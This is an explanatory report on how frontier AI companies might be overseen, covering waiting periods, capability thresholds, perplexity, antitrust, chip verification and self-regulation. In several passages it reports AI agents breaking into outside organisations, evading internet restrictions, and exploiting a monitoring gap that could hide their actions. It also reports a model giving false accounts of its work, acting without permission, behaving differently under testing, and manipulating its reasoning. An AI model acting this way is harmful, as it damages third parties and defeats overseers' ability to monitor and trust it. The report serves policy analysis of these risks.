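Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. Still, it makes sense that the delay would be small, because a company working with a model two or three months old loses only a little speed.

Waiting also gives people time to study a new model before it starts shaping its successor, and they might find something that justifies a longer delay. These estimates leave out that benefit. Two months is much more useful for this than two days, even if it barely delays superintelligence.

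Anthropic is trying a shorter wait itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work after confirming it is safe to run internally. Amodei calls this an experiment, not a permanent commitment, and concedes that the wait is much shorter than the one he wants the law to require. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

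Anthropic's other voluntary delay, of at least six weeks in the main training of its next model, probably slowed progress even less. Lifland estimates a slowdown of two or three days, because the company continued other research in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Outsiders cannot easily check either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company decides what counts as safety work. The line between safety work and product work is blurry, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. There is some evidence that the training delay was real, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement can bring legal trouble.

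A legally required wait before internal deployment would need firmer rules. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the wait begin when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the exact numbers that make up the model. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but it no longer matches if anyone changes even one of those numbers. The developer could use that version only for safety tests until the wait was over.

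The proposal also tries to stop a company from avoiding the rule by improving its model in many small steps, none big enough to count. Under annawang's rule, the wait would apply as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so small steps would add up. The developer would make that judgement first, and would face a penalty if it claimed that a model was exempt and the claim later proved wrong. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early, for example to fight a harmful model already causing damage. An auditor with the hash would know which model had to wait, but would still need access to the company's computers to know whether anyone was using it.

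### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold would stop only models that had become dangerous, whereas a waiting period applies to every big improvement. Under Amodei's fifth principle, if a model could break into a well-defended network without help, a regulator might bar its developer from running it until it was very hard to steal. Diario TI reports that a qualified agency such as CAISI would choose the thresholds, and that Amodei suggested no specific values for them.

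Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. A cap is easier to enforce because inspectors can count chips before anyone trains the model. But a company that finds a more efficient method can build a better model with the same number of chips, and such methods already account for a large part of recent progress. Thresholds avoid this problem because they are based on what the model can do.

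Lifland shares his colleagues' doubts about judging models case by case, and would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A cap would slow research even if regulators had not noticed a problem, but it would also slow harmless work. Another weakness of thresholds is that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI expects models to get better at noticing tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A regulator could combine thresholds with a computing cap, in case the tests miss a danger.

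OpenAI also wants thresholds, but Altman and Brockman would have the companies agree on them and have developers show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that could help define these thresholds. Companies would promise not to pass a certain score until they could monitor their models well enough, for instance with a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plan names nobody to check that companies keep this promise and sets no penalty for breaking it.

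### Perplexity as a common measure

Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Engineers test it on text that they left out of its training. If the text has N tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually appeared the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, with n = N, then:

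perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / N)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. The cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, and perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

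OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of this figure, known as log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. It would be about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. The Free Press Journal gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki said that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerge below 0.8. He expects more to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

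Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that engineers can calculate with little computation during training, and because it takes account of more efficient methods, which a count of chips does not. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure to track, and Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a shared yardstick. OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing its scores, since rivals can now see how far it has got.

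Log-perplexity is much less useful for comparing companies, partly because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, so that the logarithms of their probabilities add up to −100 for each. One splits the page into 100 tokens and gets a log-perplexity of 100/100 = 1.00. The other splits it into 80 and gets 100/80 = 1.25, which looks worse although the model is just as good.

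Companies could fix this by dividing by the number of characters in the page instead of the number of tokens. They would also have to keep the test text out of everyone's training data and all use the same text, because some writing is easier to predict. A neutral laboratory with a secret set of texts could do this, but it would need access to each company's unreleased models.

The score also covers only pretraining, which no correction of this kind would fix. After pretraining, companies train a model further to reason and use tools. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. By this measure, OpenAI made little progress in a period when its models learned to reason through long problems and work as agents. A company that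 reached a perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models by other means.

Other experts have similar doubts. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers said a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said that companies' scores are not directly comparable. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. That makes it hard to choose a safe limit, because regulators would be guessing which abilities lie just beyond it. The scores are more useful as a warning, because if one company's score starts to fall much faster than before, something important has probably changed in its research.

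### Why an agreement to slow down may break the law

OpenAI's plan depends on an agreement between competitors, which may be illegal. The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two bakers agree to bake fewer loaves, customers pay more, and the bakers can't defend the agreement by arguing that eating less bread is healthier. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years for serious violations, and customers who lost money can sue for three times their losses.

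AI companies that agreed on a maximum capability, or on how long to wait between models, would be limiting what they sell and how fast they improve it. They would say they did it for safety, but the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A national society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, saying that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court ruled that the society could not use this defence because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

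Agreements to hold back technology can also lead to legal trouble. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution, and the companies settled. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have a better motive, but they too would be agreeing not to race ahead of one another.

Companies can usually agree on how to test a model or warn each other about a security flaw without this risk, because neither limits what they sell. Each company can also decide on its own to slow down. Companies can lobby together for a legal limit, and if Congress passes one, they are obeying the law when they stop at it. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust rules.

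Amodei expects some useful coordination to need government support, but OpenAI has offered to work with other frontier companies with or without it. Coordinating without that support is fairly safe legally for shared tests, but much riskier for the capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November. The legal risk is a good argument for setting such limits by law, though the companies could use it as an excuse to do nothing until Congress acts.

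### Verified international limits

A US law would not bind companies in China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research in the United States as soon as possible to show China that the US was serious, and then try to negotiate. If that failed, he would let companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good, although the group had earlier described a plan in which an international deal came first.

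Altman proposes an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Member governments fund the agency, which can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't punish a country itself. Altman's forum could at least deny uncertified countries access to American models and markets.

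Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would mostly track where advanced chips are and check what they are being used for. People could continue to use today's AI systems. The treaty's restrictions on research would be harder to enforce, because such work may need only a few people and a small number of computers.

The inspectors would have to find nearly all the chips. Suppose a country hid 1,000 of them, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they would perform 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the Sanders–Casar bill's limit of 10²⁵ total operations in about 116 days. A country that wanted to go well beyond the frontier would need far more chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. Inspectors therefore have a good chance of catching a big violation but a much smaller chance of catching a modest one.

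OpenAI argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Chip inspections would be less intrusive while large training runs still need thousands of specialised chips, but more intrusive methods might become necessary if that changes. A country can also refuse to cooperate. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. The expulsion gave other governments a warning, but they might have much less time to respond to a similar warning about AI.

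### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who checks | What they see, and when | What they can forbid | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by competitors | Rival companies | A new model, for a week or two before release | Nothing | Probably the reviewers | Rivals gain from delaying each other, and the review comes after internal use has begun |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent teams such as METR | Training, internal use and finished models, all year round | Nothing | Unsettled; a levy on companies would protect independence | Without a law, the company controls access |
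| Standards body | Technical staff under federal oversight | Models that developers submit before release | Nothing at first; perhaps sales in the US later | Industry | Careless developers can stay away at first, and funders may gain influence |
| Mandatory testing | A government agency or licensed testers | Risk assessments and test results, from the start of training | Training, internal use and release | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | No accepted test for loss of control |
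| A 60- to 90-day wait | An auditor or agency | Which model is new, and who uses it | Use of the new model to build more capable ones | Developers bear the delay | Research continues with the previous model |
| Capability thresholds | An agency, in Amodei's plan; unsettled in OpenAI's | Test scores, during and after training | Going past a threshold without enough safeguards | Taxpayers or developers | Nobody knows where to set the limits, and an agreement without a law may breach antitrust rules |
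| International limits | Inspectors from an international body | The location and use of advanced chips, all year round | Training above an agreed size | Member governments | Countries can hide chips or expel inspectors |

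## Why might AI companies be unable to regulate themselves?

Frontier companies already regulate themselves to some extent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written policy for handling dangerous models, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed some work though no law required it. People who want outside checks doubt that self-regulation can ever be enough. They argue that most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on people outside the company, that those people can't see what the company knows, and that any company slowing down alone loses ground to its rivals.

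### Who pays for an accident

A company that rushes a model to market gets the profit from being early but may pay for only part of any damage the model causes. Economists call damage that falls on other people an externality.

Suppose a two-month delay for safety work would cost a company $2 billion, and skipping the delay would leave a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is 0.01 × $500 billion, or $5 billion, so society is better off with the delay. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $0.5 billion, so it has a financial reason to skip the delay even if nobody there is reckless.

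The organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 had not agreed to be part of any test. Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents hacked four other services in July, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic's Claude hacked three organisations, Google's Gemini three companies and Meta's Muse one. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

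The known damage was small. In one case, agents took information that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had already published and posted it elsewhere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The incidents show that outsiders bear some of the risk, but not that the risk is enormous. Companies bear some of it too, since the agents in July also got into OpenAI's own network, which gave the company a selfish reason to improve its security.

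Courts could in principle solve the problem by making companies pay for all the damage they cause. A company that expected to pay the full $500 billion would choose the delay even if no regulator required it. But victims would have to prove whose agent harmed them. KTVU reported that when agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce thought their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. And no company could compensate people for a disaster that killed most of them, so lawsuits would do more to prevent ordinary break-ins than the catastrophes that Amodei or Hinton fear.

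### What outsiders don't know

A company's staff can see its training runs, failed tests and security alerts, while everyone else relies mostly on what the company publishes. This makes being careful less profitable. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers stop offering good ones. Similarly, customers who can't tell which AI company is careful have little reason to pay it more.

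Several companies were slow to reveal incidents in 2026:

- Google's model broke into the three companies in May. Google disclosed this on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.
- In September, evidence emerged that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. OpenAI had not disclosed it, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.
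- OpenAI was also slow to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public, as SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

The Medicare case is the most serious of these because a health insurer holds patients' private information. An organisation that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its passwords, check what the intruder saw or warn anyone. OpenAI could decide how quickly to tell the people in Canberra who needed to act.

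AI companies disclose some incidents themselves, and much of the public evidence against them comes from these disclosures. Anthropic found its three break-ins by going back through 141,000 test runs, and then announced them on its website. OpenAI had published six other reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by the end of September, according to the Los Angeles Times, and introduced a framework for investigating and disclosing such cases. But nobody outside the companies can tell how many incidents are missing from these reports.

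Managers don't always know what is going on either. Until the summer, OpenAI closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune that closely monitoring agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". METR and Redwood Research later reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. So inspectors can also help a company by finding problems its staff have missed.

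Even with full access, inspectors would still share some of the staff's blind spots, because both would read the same written reasoning from the models. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has warned that advanced models can manipulate that reasoning, according to Kahn.

### Slowing down alone

The employees who signed the July statement said "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each make the sensible choice both end up worse off.

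Suppose there are two companies, A and B, and each either slows down or races. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting profits, market position and its own safety:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 9 |
| **A races** | A gets 9, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If company B slows down, company A gets 9 by racing and 6 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Whatever B does, A gets 3 more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 4 each, although they could have had 6 each if both had slowed down. The numbers don't include the effects on everyone else, who may suffer much more from a race than either company does.

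Now add an inspector who detects racing with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*. Racing now costs a company *pF* on average. Since racing is worth an extra 3, a company will slow down only if *pF* is more than 3:

- If the inspector catches half of all racing (*p* = 0.5), the penalty must exceed 6.
- If the inspector catches a tenth of it (*p* = 0.1), the penalty must exceed 30.

A penalty of 30 is more than three times the best result a company can get in this game, and a company might not be able to pay it. So governments would struggle to make up for weak inspections with heavy fines. An embedded evaluator could greatly improve the chance of detection but couldn't impose the penalty, so these proposals work better together.

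Inspectors can also penalise a company that has slowed down. If they do so with probability *q*, slowing down is the better choice only if (*p* − *q*)*F* is more than 3. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2, the penalty has to exceed 10 instead of 6. Such mistakes are a danger in AI because safety work and product work are hard to tell apart.

The game makes self-regulation look less feasible than it is, because it assumes the companies meet only once, while real companies compete for years. Suppose each company promises to slow down as long as the other does, and to race in every later round if the other ever races. A company that breaks the promise gains 3 in that round, then gets 4 instead of 6 in every later one. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses total 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than 3 when *d* is above 0.6. Two patient companies could therefore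 keep the agreement without any outside penalty.

But each company would have to be able to tell whether the other was racing, and both would have to expect many more rounds. A company that thinks the first to automate AI research will win permanently has little reason to care about later rounds.

The number 9 may also be too high. If a company's leaders think racing could cause a disaster that destroys their own company, winning the race might be worth only 5. Slowing is then the better choice if the rival slows (6 against 5), but racing is still better if the rival races (4 against 1). In this case, each company needs only proof that the other has slowed down, not a threat. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have both said they would support slowing down if others did, which is consistent with these lower payoffs. If they mean it, inspectors who can only report what they see could be enough.

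Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on staff and customers rewarding caution and on rivals copying it. In the original game, a company would choose to slow down if that earned it a bonus of more than 3. There is some evidence that companies copy one another. ABC News reported that after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

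But admitting inspectors barely slows a company down. Anthropic has been less willing to adopt the more demanding measures it recommends. For example, Landymore (2026) points out in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's 14-day wait for new models is much shorter than the 60 days Amodei had called for. If staff and customers rewarded caution as much as Amodei suggests, Anthropic would probably have chosen a longer wait.

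### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made a much stronger promise in its 2023 safety policy, which committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

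The old pledge required Anthropic to slow down even if its rivals raced, which is the worst result for a company in the game. Under the new policy, Anthropic slows down only when its competitive position allows it. The new policy therefore protects the public least in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

A reasonable defence of the change is that if the most careful company stops while the others carry on, the public might be no safer, and the industry would lose the company most likely to set a good example. But this defence implies that Anthropic can't protect the public by itself. The episode also shows how little a voluntary rule binds the company that wrote it, since Anthropic could withdraw the pledge without anyone's permission.

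OpenAI at least partly kept a similar promise. Its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pause development if a model reached a "Critical" level of danger, Forlini reported. In August, when OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity, it halted some of the training but continued other work on the model under stricter controls. That month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team that checked models for catastrophic risks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each kind of risk now report to its head of safety. People outside the company have no good way to tell whether the new arrangement is weaker.

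### What the companies stopped in 2026

The best evidence that AI companies can be cautious despite competition comes from the summer and autumn of 2026. Much of what OpenAI stopped during that time was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | Cost, according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | "Great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work |
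| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Part of the same delays |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | A "real competitive cost" |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | No figure |
| Anthropic, November | The main training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | "Costly delays" in releasing and using models |

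OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the summer pause to the Hugging Face attack and the signs of danger in Astra. The company used the time to isolate its test systems from the internet and watch its models more closely. It estimates that the monitoring requires about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but this excludes the cost of delaying research, which is likely larger.

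OpenAI had also suspended use of one of its models before the public knew about the company's role in the attack. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before OpenAI admitted that role, describes the model, which the company had trained to work on long tasks. When some staff began using it, it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. The company cut off access and restored it only after writing new tests and adding monitoring.

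The September pause began with a smaller escape on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, so they seem to have taken much longer than the company's own rule allows. If that rule had been a legal requirement, a regulator could have asked OpenAI to explain the delay.

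The public also heard about this pause late. OpenAI says it lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause*. Training resumed on October 1, so the pause must have begun around September 20. OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, hours after revealing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites, and announced the resumption on October 23.

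OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor in some safety tests. The model sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done and continued tasks without asking the user's permission, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a "trade-off" in anything to do with safety. The news came out a day before the company's developer conference, where it has often announced new products.

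Anthropic used its delay to strengthen security and alignment. It moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

### How much the pauses prove

These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the game, in which no company ever slows down alone. Anthropic's delay is the clearest case, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it and no rival had promised to match it. ABC News reported that OpenAI also said it would put off going public in 2026 while it worked on safety. Slowing down alone doesn't always ruin a company, either. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months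 because it was unsure about the model's safety. Anthropic still raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, and investors valued it at around $1.3 trillion soon afterwards.

But most of the 2026 pauses were short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 16 days after announcing the summer pause, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release, but outsiders don't know when it would otherwise have come out.

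Amodei says that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If the lead is three months, an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of it and a six-week delay nearly half. By that measure, Anthropic made a substantial sacrifice. But the company continued other research during the delay, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that it had kept releasing new models in recent months.

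The pauses were also easiest to justify when caution helped the company. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or ignores their limits, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have been a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Self-regulation should work fairly well for faults like these, because users notice them and can switch to a competitor. It is less reliable when the harm falls on strangers, as it did at Hugging Face, where OpenAI made its biggest changes after the damage.

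Outside pressure probably contributed to the pauses too. By September, lawmakers and researchers were demanding that the companies slow down, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to fear stricter laws if they did nothing. Nobody can measure how much this pressure mattered, but if it mattered a lot, the pauses are weaker evidence of what companies would do without it.

The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to start again. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expects to have to pause again. Before resuming, it tested its defences by having AI agents try to break out, and it fixed the flaws they found. The test was sensible, but the people who judged the results worked for the company, which was losing money while training was paused.

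The pauses weaken the claim that companies can't slow down at all without a law, but on balance they support outside oversight. They show that companies can stop training when they want to, so an order to stop would be practical. However, the companies could not prove to outsiders that they had stopped for long enough, or make their rivals take the same precautions.

One careless company can undo much of what its rivals achieve on safety. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If one company neglects safety and its chance rises to 10%, the total becomes 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.9), or about 13.5%. Even if the other four halved their own risk, the total would still be about 11.8%.

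Some of the people running these companies agree that promises are not enough. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, but he also wants auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce the safety policies that companies now write for themselves. Amodei says legislation is necessary because even one company that fails to follow safety standards could put the public at risk.

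## What are the arguments against new oversight, and how well do they hold?

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagree with Amodei about the need for a law. When other company heads called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, both men replied that each company can make its own AI safe. Huang added that the industry needs no new rules at all. This is the only common objection that applies to every form of oversight. The others apply mainly to particular forms, and some of the people who raise them want governments to regulate AI companies more.

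### Lawsuits and customers

Zuckerberg says AI companies already face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, so each has good reason to train them at a safe speed, as Huamani reported. Huang says a company should take its time and release something only when it is confident that the market will appreciate it. "The market forces are already there," he said. Their case has strengths, since a company knows its own model better than a distant official does, and a court can examine what went wrong instead of guessing in advance.

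Anthropic is their best example. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said the company held back its Mythos model for four months, and it still completed the largest stock-market listing on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced that it would delay training its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Nobody can tell how much of the rise was a reward for caution. Anthropic had also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

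Customers do little to protect strangers such as Hugging Face. Lawsuits are also limited, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $20 million (1% of $2 billion). They would lose money by spending $50 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though it would prevent 20 times that much in expected damage.

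Compulsory insurance could help because insurers would charge careless companies more, but they may not know what to charge. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies.

Huang's company, Nvidia, shows how hard it is for a firm to police itself. US law bars it from selling its best chips to China, so it had a strong reason to keep them out. Yet Huang admitted to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that smugglers had probably got computers containing these chips into China, according to dpa-AFX's *Huang Admits In Bipartisan Grilling AI Chips Were Likely Smuggled To China* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asks for a partnership with the government.

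Liability can also be combined with regulation. Amodei wants both, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*. Zuckerberg's argument would be much stronger if victims of the 2026 break-ins won damages and insurers began offering careful companies cheaper cover.

### Is AI an ordinary technology?

Yann LeCun thinks nobody knows how to build the kind of AI that people fear. In 2024 he compared demands to control superintelligence to calling for rules on jet airliners in 1925. He has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because text teaches them too little about the physical world, and he left Meta to build a different kind of AI at his own start-up. He also thinks that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and that engineers will be able to give future systems goals and limits that the systems cannot override. He would regulate products, such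 as self-driving cars, but not research.

LeCun has sometimes been wrong about what language models can't do. In January 2022 he said even a vastly more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Later models answered such questions easily. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed neither superintelligence nor a wish to dominate to break into another company.

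His comparison with aviation is a good argument against detailed rules for machines that nobody has designed, but a poor one against oversight in general, because the United States began certifying aircraft and investigating crashes in 1926, long before jet airliners existed. Officials later applied what they had learned to jets.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI could matter as much as electricity but expect its effects to spread over decades, because people have to reorganise their work around a new technology. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, since they had to redesign whole factories. People also have good reason to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In 2021, outside researchers found that a widely used tool for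 predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had missed two-thirds of cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it. A very capable system can do little harm if it has few permissions and people monitor it closely, and organisations already use such controls on employees and ordinary software. Narayanan and Kapoor would also rather help society withstand attacks, for instance by strengthening hospital networks, than try to stop dangerous AI from spreading. They support incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Their argument therefore counts against bans, licences and capability thresholds, but hardly at all against inspectors who gather information.

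The Hugging Face incident is evidence for both sides. Slow adoption gave no protection, because the agents broke out while OpenAI was still testing them. But ordinary security, such as closer monitoring of the agents' shared storage, might have prevented much of the damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on whether such controls will keep working as agents improve. Independent testers could check this by having agents built on each new model try to escape a well-defended network, then publishing how many succeeded and how quickly staff noticed. If escapes became rarer as models became more capable, their case would look very strong.

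Polls of experts are less useful because they show that worry about AI is common in the field, but not whether it is justified. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median AI researcher in a survey by the research group AI Impacts saw about a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone. In the group's 2023 survey, the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, and only about 15% of those contacted took part.

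### Does fear of extinction hide present harm?

Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team until 2020, and the linguist Emily Bender think the debate is about the wrong subject. They argue that lawmakers have little time, and that discussing machines that might exist one day takes it away from people whom AI is hurting now. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man named Robert Williams in 2020, for example, after face-recognition software matched his photograph to a thief's. Gebru and Bender also think that talk of a machine with a mind of its own shifts blame away from the companies that choose what to build.

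But they don't oppose oversight. In their 2023 reply to the pause letter, they and their co-authors asked for regulation that forces companies to be open. They wanted people to know when text or images were machine-made, and companies to document their training data. Three years later, Amodei asked for different rules, but he too wanted outsiders to see what companies prefer to keep private.

A single measure can often serve both causes. An inspector who can examine training data might find stolen personal information as well as signs that a model will deceive its users. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts emotion recognition at work and puts safety duties on the makers of the most capable general models. But some measures serve only one cause, such as tracking advanced chips across borders, which would not have helped Williams.

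The distinction between present and future harm has also changed since 2023. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's public health insurance system, which threatened patients' privacy and was also the kind of behaviour that people worried about loss of control want to study.

Survey experiments have found little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harm, but they don't measure what happens in a legislature. Measuring that would require counting hearings, staff and money. If an agency with 100 inspectors moved 60 of them to superintelligence without replacing them, Gebru and Bender would be right about that agency.

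### Can officials judge a model?

Elon Musk doubts that officials who don't build frontier models can tell whether one is fit for release. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was harsher, telling NBC in 2023 that there was "no one in the government who can get it right". A few companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, and it goes out of date within months. A regulator that lacks this knowledge might block a safe model, or approve a dangerous one and give the public false confidence.

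Governments can get some of this knowledge by hiring people who have it. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist. By the end of 2025, its staff had found ways round the safeguards of every model they had tested.

Access may matter as much as talent. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could study the model's inner workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. The experiment was very small, with four teams and one model, but it suggests that outsiders with an employee's access can find things that equally skilled outsiders without it would miss.

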